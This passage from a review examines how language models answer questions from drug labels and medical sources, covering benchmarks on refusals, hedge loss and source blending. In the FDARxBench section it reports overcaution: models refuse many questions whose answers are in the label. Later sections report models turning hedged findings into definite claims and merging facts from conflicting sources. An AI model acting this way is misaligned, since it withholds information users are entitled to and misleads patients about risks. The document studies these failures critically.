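Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with FDA staff who assess generic drugs to build *FDARxBench*, which measures how well models answer questions from drug labels. The staff compare each generic with an approved reference drug, which involves reading long labels closely. The benchmark has 17,223 questions on 700 labels. Of these questions, 9,888 are factual and can be answered from one section of a label, 3,400 require two sections, and 3,935 have no answer in the label.

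GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the questions from passages of the labels. Three FDA reviewers rated a sample of 50 for relevance, and a model then rated the rest using the same instructions. For example, asking how food affects the absorption of the painkiller Zorvolex was a good question, but asking whether the drug causes cancer in mice was a poor one, because the answer would rarely affect how anyone uses it.

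The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| What the model received | Factual questions | Two-section questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 22% | 34% |
| The question and the right passages | 79% | 74% |
| The question and the whole label | 53% | 40% |

Every model scored between 78% and 82% on factual questions when given the right passage, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 56% when given the whole label, which contains the same passage. The average label is only about 7,700 tokens long, slightly shorter than the ten passages that OpenAI's retrieval service returns by default, taken together. Accuracy on factual questions tended to be lower for longer labels (correlation -0.57).

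Some of the drop came from refusals. On average, the models declined to answer 17% of the factual questions and 28% of the two-section questions, even though the label contained the answers. They correctly declined 97% of the unanswerable questions. Refusals may help explain why GPT-5.1 answered 52% of the two-section questions correctly without the label but only 46% with it. A false refusal can also be dangerous if it leads a patient to believe that the label has no warning about her condition.

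The scoring probably understates how well the models did. Another model graded the answers against a short reference answer. When people checked 19 of its grades on factual questions, it had accepted no answer that they rejected, but it had rejected a third of those they accepted. Xiong and colleagues also acknowledge that the reference answers come from narrow selections of text, so the grader may mark down a more complete answer. For example, a model could lose credit for adding a relevant condition from another section.

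The researchers scored citations by comparing the passages a model cited with the passages used to write the question. The score, called F1, is high only if the model cites most of the expected passages and few others. The best scores were 0.53 on factual questions and 0.46 on two-section questions, out of 1. But labels often repeat important facts, despite FDA's advice, and a model that cites a different passage with the same fact gets no credit. Xiong and colleagues suggest accepting any equivalent passage and checking separately whether the cited text supports each claim.

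A separate test of retrieval helps explain the missed passages. Keyword search ranked the right passage first for 56% of factual questions, compared with 42% for the better of two semantic methods. Standardised label wording probably favours keyword search. Combining keyword and semantic search did best, at 58%, but the right passage was still missing from the top ten results for 19% of factual questions.

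None of these scores measures dropped qualifiers. One question is about the recommended starting dose of WAKIX, a narcolepsy drug, in adults. The reference answer is 8.9 mg once daily, but the same sentence on the label also includes an increase after seven days, up to a stated maximum. Leaving out the increase is fine here because the question was only about the starting dose. If a patient asked "How much WAKIX should I take?", the same answer could keep them on too low a dose, particularly if the model also dropped the word "starting".

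### Checking an answer against the label

Lopez-Martinez, in *Trustworthiness in Medical Product Question Answering by Large Language Models*, proposed a more direct check in 2024. Lopez-Martinez, a researcher at Amazon, wanted to find statements about medicines that go beyond what FDA has approved. The method has four steps:

1. Software divides the answer into sentences, and a language model splits these into claims.
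2. A second model assigns each claim to one of three label sections (indications and usage, warnings and precautions, or adverse reactions) or to "other".
3. For every claim outside "other", Claude 3 Sonnet reads the whole label and decides whether the claim is supported, not supported or irrelevant.
4. If any of these claims contradicts the label, the whole answer counts as defective.

Lopez-Martinez wrote 20 question templates and applied them to 100 prescription drugs. Claude 3 Sonnet's 2,000 answers yielded 55,388 claims, about 28 per answer. All 100 claims in a sample matched what the answers had stated. The best model for assigning claims to sections had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.77. Lopez-Martinez reports its F1 as 0.91, which must be a mistake, possibly a misprint for 0.81, because an average F1 cannot be higher than the midpoint of the precision and recall.

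To test the third step, Lopez-Martinez paired each of 453 claims with the right drug's label and with a randomly chosen drug's label. An annotator judged all 906 pairs, and Claude's verdicts agreed well with the annotator's (overall F1 of 0.87). Claude identified 81% of the unsupported claims.

This test was probably easier than finding a dropped condition. Half of the pairs used a label for a different drug, where the mismatch is often obvious. A missing age limit or a warning that has become a prohibition is much harder to notice, and the results do not separate such cases.

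The paper does not report how often Claude's answers departed from the right label, but its counts imply a minimum. The annotator found 418 supported pairs in total. Even if all of them involved the right label, at least 35 of the 453 claims, or 8%, had no support in the label of the drug they described.

The method also leaves out some of the most important parts of a label. Contraindications, doses and drug interactions have no category, so claims about them can end up in "other", which nobody checks and which held 9% of claims in the test set. Warnings that the answer omits are not checked either, because only statements in the answer become claims. An answer could therefore describe a drug's uses accurately, leave out its boxed warning and still pass.

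### Looking for omitted warnings

To count omissions, a checker has to start from the label, list the conditions that matter for the question, and see which of them the answer keeps. Deciding which conditions matter is the hard part, since no useful answer can repeat a whole label. An answer about a missed dose doesn't need to list every contraindication, but a pregnant woman who asks whether she can take a drug needs the pregnancy warning.

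*ClinicalRAG* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at the drug company Merck that cross-checks every statement in a drug label, with 96.1% accuracy in internal validation. The tool is meant to catch mistakes in the label itself and doesn't examine AI answers.

Sometimes the warning is missing before the model writes anything. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) took 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a medical database that links drugs to the diseases they treat and to conditions that make them unsafe. For each drug, they selected three links of each kind and searched for the disease names in several sources. The FDA figures cover the 472 drugs for which they found a label.

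| Source | Indications named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20% | 10% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26% | 11% |
| Whole FDA label | 24% | 23% |
| Matching section of the FDA label | 19% | 3% |

All the percentages are low, partly because PrimeKG often lists a specific form of a disease where the text names only the general one. The comparison between columns is more informative. Wikipedia and research abstracts name a drug's uses about twice as often as its contraindications, while whole labels name both about equally. Half of the PubMed searches were specifically for adverse effects and contraindications, but this raised the share of contraindications found by only 1.2 percentage points. The problem also predates chatbots. Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2011 review of Wikipedia's articles on five statins, which found no incorrect statements but frequent omissions of contraindications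 and drug interactions.

The last row of the table shows why a system should search the whole label. The contraindications section named only 3% of the contraindications in PrimeKG. Most of the others that appeared in the label were in the boxed warning, the warnings and precautions, or the section on specific populations. PrimeKG also uses "contraindication" more loosely than FDA does. Annotators classed more than 80% of the sentences that named a PrimeKG contraindication as warnings or precautions, and only about 10% as formal prohibitions. A system that relied on PrimeKG could present many warnings as prohibitions.

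The researchers then gave three small open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a retrieved passage. When the passage named the right disease, accuracy rose by 14 points on contraindications and 11 points on indications, so the models could use a safety fact when they had it. Switching from Wikipedia and PubMed to the FDA label raised accuracy on contraindications from 40% to 56% when the label named the condition, but lowered accuracy by 5 points when the label did not. Labels omitted the condition more often than they named it, so the gain across all 346 contraindication questions was only about 3 points.

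These models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and are much weaker than current commercial ones, and picking a disease from a list is easier than mentioning it unprompted. The results therefore do not show how often a chatbot would leave out a warning, but they do suggest when it might give a wrong one. The models chose "Not enough information to tell" more often when a passage did not mention the disease at all than when it named only the broader family of diseases. In the latter case, they often chose a related disease instead.

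## Lost uncertainty: when "may" becomes "does"

The wording of a drug label also reflects how strong the evidence is. A warning needs reasonable evidence but not proof, so Orvelin's label might state that the drug "may cause kidney damage". An answer that changes this to "causes kidney damage" keeps the same drug, patients and harm, but presents a suspected effect as an established one. Linguists call words such as "may", "possible", "suggests" and "appears to" hedges.

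Two experiments measured what happens to hedges when models reword a text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, compared single sentences before and after rewriting. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tracked doctors' expressions of doubt in summaries and plain-language versions of hospital documents. Both report high rates of change, but these rates need some explanation.

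### Certainty, truth and confidence

Certainty here means how sure the wording sounds. Thelwall, drawing on work by Hyland, separates it from the strength of the evidence and from how widely other researchers accept the claim. It is also separate from whether the claim is true. Even if later trials proved that Orvelin reduces relapses, Passage B in the invented example would not support that claim, because its wording is only that Orvelin "may" do so.

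The model's own confidence, the probability it assigns to a claim, is a separate matter. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% turn out to be true. A model might assign a high probability to Orvelin working because of its training data. But if it cites Passage B, readers will assume that the certainty comes from the trial, so the "may" has to stay.

Certainty and scope can change independently. When ChatGPT-3.5 summarised the coffee trial, it widened the scope by switching to the present tense, but it also added a hedge, "The results suggest", that was not in the original sentence. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims in their experiment often contained hedges. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead removed a hedge when it paraphrased a sentence about prescribing antibiotics, although the claim still covered the same doctors and decisions. In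 the original, the culture of a medical specialty and the influence of peers "appears to be" important, whereas in the paraphrase the decision "is heavily influenced" by them.

A claim can also become less certain than its source. It will often still pass a citation check, because the weaker claim follows from the stronger one. But it can still mislead. A patient who reads that a drug "may" cause birth defects could mistake an established danger for a theoretical one.

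### Comparing two sentences

Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion with a function *c* that gives the certainty of any text on a scale from 0 to 1. For an original text *x*ₒ and a model's version *x*ₘ, the change in certainty is

δ = *c*(*x*ₘ) − *c*(*x*ₒ)

The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero, whether the rewritten sentence sounds more certain than the original (δ > 0) or less certain (δ < 0). If 30 of 100 rewritten sentences sound more certain and 20 sound less certain, the rate is 50%.

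*c* is hard to measure. Earlier classifiers scored each text on its own and gave almost any confident sentence a score near the maximum. One scored a sentence with "These findings suggested" at 0.997 and a version with "strongly support" at 0.999. The researchers instead had a model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts. They were labeled Text A and Text B, with no sign of which was the original, and the model chose one of five verdicts from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It compared every pair twice, once in each order. If both verdicts favored the same text, the weaker one counted, and if they favored different texts, the pair counted as a tie.

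The test used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they contained a hedge. Five models paraphrased all the findings and X-ray sentences. They also rewrote the scientific findings in the role of a *New York Times* journalist and put the X-ray sentences into simpler language. The table gives the distortion rates and the number of increases in certainty for each decrease.

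| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
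| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The paper's abstract reports distortion in "up to 75%" of outputs. That figure comes from the news task and includes decreases as well as slight changes. Counting only the "clearly" verdicts lowers the rates for news rewriting to between 4 and 16%, so most of the changes are small, such as "may be more important" becoming "can matter more".

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. This could be partly mechanical, because a tentative sentence has more room to go up than down. To test this, the researchers ranked the original sentences by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. In science, every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the most tentative sentences, but lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50% of the most confident ones. Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened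 about 20% of the findings that were already confident. In one case, the "We show" in "We show that this single meal had an overall and long-lasting impact" became "Our analysis proves".

Larger models were not consistently better at preserving certainty. On the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of sentences, compared with 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 changed 46%, slightly more than GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4 weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them, making 31% of the findings less certain and 15% more certain. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

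The rates were lower when the models reworded whole documents. In 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims, with 3 to 11 increases for every decrease. In full X-ray findings, which are mostly plain description, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5% of sentences. These figures are preliminary because nobody has compared the document-level judge with human readers.

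### Can anyone measure certainty reliably?

People often disagree about how sure a sentence sounds. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated this on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings ranged from 60 to 80 for "The general consensus is that Cómbita's founding year is 1586" and from 45 to 65 for "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021".

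Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare 240 of their sentence pairs, with about 11 people judging each pair. Agreement was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (read like kappa). GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human verdict, while the typical participant's verdicts had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the other participants. The model is therefore a better guide to the average reader's judgment than one person is, but its verdict on any single pair could easily be wrong. Random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of pairs, but a consistent bias would remain.

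In a test on sentence pairs with known differences in certainty, GPT-5.4-mini, using an earlier prompt, recognised 99 of 100 decreases and 91 of 100 increases. It also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, 9 of them upward and 4 downward. Some of the measured distortion is therefore probably noise, and GPT-5.4-nano's 13% on simplified X-ray sentences is no higher than this false-alarm rate. The 9 to 4 split is about as uneven as the results for most models, although 13 cases are too few to establish a bias towards reporting increases. Some of these pairs may really have differed, since the researchers agreed only slightly when they labelled such pairs by hand (kappa of 0.22).

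A second evaluator, a small classifier trained on human certainty ratings, scored each text separately and further supports the upward tendency. Its rates on the news task were lower, between 29 and 42% for the five models, but all five still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Its scores also showed more increases than decreases in Llama's X-ray paraphrases, where GPT-5.4-mini's had shown the opposite. Changing the evaluator heavily affects the exact rates but mostly preserves the upward tendency in these five models.

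### Rewriting a rewrite

The researchers also had each model paraphrase its own output, up to five times in a row, and compared every version with the original. Nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first round, but the change in X-ray sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku's first paraphrase was more certain than the original in 20% of cases, and its fifth in 40%. The share of less certain versions barely changed. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present".

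Each step in that chain looks harmless when compared only with the step before. X-ray reports may be more vulnerable because they have more hedges to lose, with 4.8 per 100 words compared with 1.5 in the scientific findings. The experiment does not establish this as the cause.

RAG systems can create similar chains. One model may summarise a retrieved page, a second may combine several summaries into notes, and a third may write the answer from the notes. If a checker compares the answer with the notes instead of the page, it will miss any uncertainty lost in the first two steps.

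### Doctors' doubts in summaries

A doctor may order another scan for "possible pneumonia" but go straight to treatment for "pneumonia". Du and colleagues collected 1,200 documents, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A rule-based program found 9,184 places where a phrase showed how certain the doctor was about a condition, and sorted them into five levels of certainty.

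| Level | Example of a phrase | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of" | 3,233 |
| Probable | "likely" | 2,147 |
| Possible | "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Unresolved | "indeterminate" | 467 |
| Only under investigation | "rule out" | 706 |

Three models then wrote a short summary of each document for the next doctor and a plain-language version for the patient. They did this once with a basic prompt and once with added instructions, including one not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. The percentages below cover only the conditions that the model's text still mentioned, which were 33 to 55% of the total with the basic prompt.

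| Model and task | Same level, basic prompt | Same level, added instructions | Flat assertion, basic prompt | Flat assertion, added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 39% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 34% | 43% | 45% | 40% |
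| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 38% | 48% | 43% | 34% |

With the basic prompt, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five expressions of uncertainty into flat assertions. They rarely added hedging (1 to 2%). The added instructions raised the share kept at the original level by 7 to 19 percentage points, but the best result was still only about 63%. Versions written for patients did consistently worse than summaries, even though patients are less able than doctors to notice that a doubt is missing.

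### The effect of plain negations

These percentages cover negations as well as hedges. The "certainly absent" level makes up 35% of the expressions, and it includes phrases like "no evidence of pneumonia", which express no uncertainty. A model that dropped the negation would reverse the finding.

Du and colleagues do not break down the rewriting results by level, but a calculation shows how much the negations could matter. It uses Gemini's summaries with the basic prompt and assumes that negations also made up 35% of the expressions whose conditions those summaries still mentioned. Overall, 46% of these expressions stayed at their original level. If Gemini kept every negation, it kept only 16% of the real hedges. If it kept no negations, it kept 70% of the hedges. By the same reasoning, between 5% and 59% of the hedges could have become flat assertions.

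Negations are easy to recognise, and the paper describes no case of "no pneumonia" becoming "pneumonia". This suggests that the models kept most negations but fewer hedges than the headline figures imply. However, the measurement may have missed some reworded negations. The program that built the benchmark looked for nine negative phrases, including "no" and "absence of" but not "not". The paper does not explain how the researchers measured certainty in the models' texts. If they used the same phrases, "You do not have pneumonia" could have counted as a definite statement that the patient has it. The lists also omit everyday hedges such as "there is a chance of", which could make patient versions look worse than they are.

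The labels have other weaknesses. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the expressions and found that the program had extracted 82% correctly. The paper's main text lists "suspicious for" as a sign of a probable condition, while its appendix lists it under "possible". The reported outcomes add up to only 84 to 93% of the expressions, with no explanation for the rest. The experiment is good evidence that these models often drop doctors' expressions of doubt, but it does not establish that they drop more than half of them.

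### Recognising a hedge and keeping it

The researchers also tested whether a model could classify the expressions when asked directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash definitions of the five levels and 500 expressions, 100 from each level, and it chose the right level for 78%. It was best at recognising negations (F1 of 0.95) and worst at "possible" (0.67), which it could confuse with neighbouring levels.

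When rewriting with the basic prompt, the same model had kept only 39 to 46% of expressions at their original level. Du and colleagues infer that models mainly fail to prioritise uncertainty over brevity and fluency, rather than failing to recognise it. The comparison is loose, because the classification test used a different mix of levels, pointed the model to one condition at a time and covered only one model. The gains from the added instructions fit the explanation, since a model that could not recognise hedges would struggle to keep more of them on request. However, those instructions also told the models to use only information from the source and to preserve its level of detail, so the sentence about hedges may not account for all of the gains.

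Belem and colleagues added their instructions one at a time. Telling models to preserve the meaning and not to invent anything reduced distortion, but increases in certainty still outnumbered decreases by about the same ratio. Only the instruction to preserve the degree of certainty brought the two close to balance, and it did less to prevent errors than to balance them. With all three instructions, the average share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 51 to 40% for paraphrases and from 64 to 42% for news.

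A RAG prompt that asks for the source's level of certainty is therefore worth including, but a separate check still has to compare each claim with its passage. Averaging certainty across many answers would be a poor test, because an overstated benefit and an understated risk could cancel out.

### Does a lower temperature help?

Greedy decoding, equivalent to a temperature of 0, means the model always picks the most probable next word. When Belem and colleagues switched to it from a temperature of 1, distortion of the scientific sentences rose by 9 to 20%, mostly through increases in certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee, however, had found fewer broad conclusions at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and recommended the lower setting.

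The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Suppose a model can write either "Orvelin reduced relapses in the trial" or "Orvelin may reduce relapses". The first is narrower, since it is in the past tense and refers to one trial, but it is also more certain. A setting that makes the first sentence more likely would look better in the 2025 experiment and worse in the 2026 one.

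The tasks differed as well. The 2025 experiment used summaries of whole abstracts, where a model can choose which results and details to include, while the 2026 comparison used single sentences, where it mostly chooses the wording. The models and the higher temperatures also differed, so nobody has yet measured scope and certainty in the same outputs at both settings.

Greedy decoding might remove hedges because it always picks the most likely option at each step. If a model gives "is" a 60% chance and "may be" a 40% chance, random sampling will produce the hedge in about two of every five attempts, but greedy decoding will never produce it. This explanation is plausible and fits the increase that Belem and colleagues found, though they did not test it.

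In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models to choose a description for simulated predictions, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". At higher temperatures, the order of the descriptions matched the order of the probabilities slightly better, but the models were much less likely to give the same prediction the same description twice. A developer who lowers the temperature to get repeatable answers should therefore check separately what happens to hedges and scope.

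### Why hedges disappear

Hedges disappear partly because texts are shortened. They are easy to cut because the sentence still works without them, as when "Orvelin may reduce relapses" becomes "Orvelin reduces relapses". Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more likely to be overconfident. But even among news versions that differed from the original by at most one word, several models raised certainty in about 45 to 55% of cases. In the hospital experiment, summaries kept more of the doubts than patient versions did, even though only the summaries had to be short.

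Compression may also affect some hedges more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Conversational hedges tended to become less common while formal ones became slightly more common, so counting only formal hedges would have missed the loss.

There is good evidence that journalistic style contributes to the problem. The same models changed 5 to 27 percentage points more of the same scientific sentences when asked for news than when asked for a paraphrase. One finding was that certain studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make a wound regenerate. Claude Haiku's and Gemini's versions began with "Scientists have discovered" and "Researchers have discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence". Human journalists do this too, but the same evaluator found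 a change in only 24% of the human-written news versions, compared with 44 to 75% for the models. The comparison is rough because the journalists had more context and other aims. Journalistic style also cannot explain why the models changed so many sentences when asked only to paraphrase.

Another possibility is that models strengthen the claims they already believe. To test this, Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim and how certain they were. The answers had almost no relationship with the changes in certainty (correlation of about -0.1).

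The remaining explanations concern training, and neither experiment tested them. Models may have learned to write confidently from texts that omit hedges. They may also have learned it from human ratings, which Peters and Chin-Yee suggested as a cause of broad conclusions. Earlier research found that a preference for confident wording emerged after training on such ratings, but in question answering, not rewriting. A direct test would have the same model rewrite the same sentences before and after training on ratings.

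### Fewer hedges in the sources themselves

Scientific abstracts, which RAG systems often retrieve, have also lost hedges since chatbots became popular. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared the abstracts of 16,754 machine-learning papers submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those of 28,192 submitted after it. Hedges fell by 23%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Since the abstracts averaged 177 words, that is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Confident words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed in frequency.

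Jang and colleagues see this decline as consistent with language models removing caution from authors' drafts. They argue that if research norms had changed, confident words should have become more common too. That does not follow, because authors could have come to see hedges as a waste of words. Hedging fell at two large conferences, NeurIPS (by 31%) and ICLR (by 21%), so the mix of conferences does not explain the decline. But comparing two periods cannot isolate the effect of chatbots, and hedging was already declining elsewhere before ChatGPT existed. Thelwall cites a study of 2,652 articles in *Science* that found hedges became less common between 1997 and 2021.

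Whatever the cause, a citation check cannot restore a hedge that the abstract never had.

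## Blending: what models do when sources disagree

A model can overgeneralise or drop a hedge when it has only one source, but blending requires at least two. The sources may disagree or just concern different things. The first Orvelin answer blended two trials that disagreed when it claimed "an effect over twelve months". It took the benefit from a small six-month trial and the duration from a larger twelve-month trial that found no effect.

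A model that receives those two trials could also choose one and leave out the other. It might write "Orvelin had no effect on relapses" and cite the larger trial. The cited passage supports that claim, but the reader never learns that another trial found a benefit. The model could instead report the disagreement by describing both trials and their results.

A model can legitimately combine sources that don't disagree. For example, it can use two passages to work out how old George Harrison was when an album came out. A claim that appears in no single source is not a blend if the cited passages together support it.

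### Types of conflict and the right response to each

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sorted the ways search results can relate to one another into five categories. For each, they defined the response they would expect from a careful person. The examples come from their benchmark, CONFLICTS.

| Relation between the sources | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
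| No conflict | One page dates the Titanic's departure to 10 April 1912, another to April 1912. | Answer directly, without suggesting any doubt. |
| Complementary information (different entities, or different readings of the question) | The "biggest" airport is King Fahd in Saudi Arabia by land area, but Atlanta by number of passengers. | Give each answer with the reading it belongs to, and don't present them as a debate. |
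| Conflicting opinions or research results | Some pages describe fasting as an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes, while another advises people with diabetes against it. | Describe the disagreement neutrally. |
| Outdated information | Pages put the number of countries with same-sex marriage at 35, 37 and 38. | Give the most recent figure. Mentioning the older ones is optional. |
| Misinformation | One page gives the wrong release date for a season of the television series *Prison Break*. | Ignore that page and give the right date. |

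Sources are complementary if one person could agree with all of them at once, and conflicting if not. For example, someone can believe both that King Fahd International Airport covers the most land and that Atlanta's airport handles the most passengers. An answer that called King Fahd "the largest and busiest airport" would still be a blend, even though the sources don't disagree.

A model should present both sides only when sources really differ in opinion or evidence. When asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model answered 258 as of May 2022 and added that other sources put the number above 260. This made an old count look like one side of a dispute. A better answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and labelled the lower numbers as older.

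Trying to reconcile sources can also go wrong. In the *Prison Break* case, the correct premiere date was 4 April 2017, but one page wrongly gave 30 May as the release date. A model wrote that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May, with a citation for each date. Each claim matches its cited page, but together they present one page's mistake as a second event. Checking each claim against its own citation would miss this error. An auditor would have to look for claims that one source supports and another contradicts, as the ConflictScore measure does.

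The right response depends on the type of conflict, which can be hard to recognise. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Google's search snippets gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full pages showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the start of a division or the release of the first cars. A system that reads only snippets could mistake the different dates for contradictions. A system also needs dates to recognise an outdated page, and it can recognise misinformation only if it has some reason to trust one page over another. That reason sometimes comes from the model's memory, which can itself conflict with the passages.

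### Two trials of different patients

Models have many chances to blend medical sources that don't contradict each other. Suppose the retriever had returned two other invented trials of Orvelin, each lasting a year, with half the patients on placebo.

> **Passage D:** Among 200 adults with colitis whose earlier treatment had failed, 30% relapsed on Orvelin and 50% on placebo.
>
> **Passage E:** Among 600 adults with newly diagnosed colitis, 20% relapsed on Orvelin and 20% on placebo.

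A user asks whether Orvelin prevents relapses, and the model writes:

> In year-long trials of 800 adults with new or treatment-resistant colitis, Orvelin cut relapses by 40% (D, E).

The 40% figure is correct for Passage D, since a fall from 50% to 30% is a relative fall of 40%. But 600 of the 800 adults, including everyone with newly diagnosed colitis, were in Passage E's trial, where the drug made no difference, so neither trial supports the claim.

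Adding up the patients does not solve the problem. Across both trials, 90 of 400 patients relapsed on Orvelin (22.5%) and 110 of 400 on placebo (27.5%), a relative fall of 18%. That figure describes neither trial's patients, because Orvelin helped one group far more than that and the other not at all. It also depends on the trials' sizes. If the second trial had enrolled 200 people instead of 600, with the same relapse rates, the combined fall would have been 29%.

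A careful answer keeps each result with its patients:

> Among adults whose earlier treatment had failed, 30% relapsed within a year on Orvelin, compared with 50% on placebo (D). Among newly diagnosed adults, however, 20% relapsed whether or not they took the drug (E).

This answer does not attribute the different results to the failure of earlier treatment, because neither passage compares the two groups. The trials might also have differed in their doses or definitions of relapse.

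Strong models can keep patient groups apart, at least when checking a claim. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave models a claim about the cancer drug olaparib as follow-up treatment after a patient's first round of chemotherapy. They added a passage that reported a benefit in patients whose cancer had come back. GPT-5.5 left this passage out of its judgment in all five runs, and did the same with out-of-scope evidence on two other treatments. However, the researchers had already specified the claim and its population, whereas a model answering an open question has to decide which patients its claim covers.

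### How often models merge facts

Few experiments have counted blended answers. The clearest count comes from *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024), which studied one kind of blending, where a model confuses people, places or things that share a name. Lee, Ye and Choi built 36,098 questions from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the different subjects a name can refer to. Each question comes with passages about at least two of those subjects.

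One question was when "Senator Grundy" served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 7B answered that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. Both sets of dates are in the passages, but the model combined them as if they belonged to one senator.

Lee and colleagues called an answer "merged" if it gave facts about several subjects without saying which subject each fact belonged to, and they considered this the most problematic type of answer. For example, "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio" combines the birthplaces of three judges. When the prompt contained only the relevant passages, each of five models gave merged answers 19 to 23% of the time. A program assigned the labels and agreed closely with a person's labels (kappa of 0.83), although it also used "merged"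 for some mixed cases that fitted no other category.

GPT-4 gave complete answers to 39% of the questions, with every fact attached to the right subject. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised this to 59% and cut its rate of merged answers from 21% to 13%. The rate of merged answers hardly changed for the other four models. All five models are now several generations old, and two later benchmarks that reuse the questions score the answers differently, so the rates for current models are unknown.

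### What CONFLICTS measured

The results from CONFLICTS mostly concern answers that are one-sided or hedge unnecessarily. Cattan and colleagues took 458 questions from earlier collections and ran most of them through Google Search. They kept the most relevant passage of up to 512 tokens from each page, about nine passages per question. Two annotators independently labelled the type of conflict and resolved their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They labelled 161 questions as having no conflict, 115 as having complementary information, 115 as having conflicting opinions or research, 62 as having outdated information and only 5 as having misinformation. Because the researchers chose questions likely to cause conflict, these shares don't describe ordinary searches.

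The models answered with citations under four conditions. In the first, they received only the question and the passages. In the second, they predicted the type of conflict, then used that prediction to write the answer in a separate step. In the third, they gave the prediction and the answer together. In the fourth, the researchers told them the correct type of conflict.

With the plain prompt, 59 to 68% of answers responded in the right way for the type of disagreement. Predicting the type in a separate step before answering raised this by 9 points on average, and predicting it in the same step as answering raised it by 5.5. Supplying the correct type raised it by 24. The table breaks down the results for the model that did best with the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on.

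| Relation between the sources | Plain prompt | Type predicted first | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Complementary information | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36% | 73% | 88% |

Nearly all the benefit of predicting the type of conflict came from questions on which opinions or research conflicted. Gemini handled about 43 more of these questions correctly. It also handled one more question involving outdated or false information correctly, but about six fewer questions with no conflict. The instruction to think about conflict therefore made the model much more willing to report a dispute, but slightly worse at questions where none existed. The best model at predicting the type was right only 65% of the time, which helps explain why supplying the correct type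 worked so much better.

Cattan and colleagues read 40 of Gemini's failed answers. On disputed questions, the model typically gave a single view or leaned heavily towards one. On complementary questions, it usually gave only one of the correct answers. When there was no conflict, or the conflict came from outdated information, it often hedged or listed several possible answers. Cattan and colleagues include the *Prison Break* answer as an example of wrongly reconciled sources, but do not count such cases.

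Citation checks would have caught few of these failures, because an answer can present only one side of a dispute and still cite sources that support every sentence. Gemini's cited passages supported 96 to 97% of its factual sentences, whichever prompt it received.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded all the answers, including its own. Its judgements of whether an answer followed the right response matched people's on 89 of 100 examples. With an error rate of around 11%, differences of two or three points between prompts mean little, but the jump from 36% to 73% is far too large for grading errors to explain.

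### Other tests of conflicting sources

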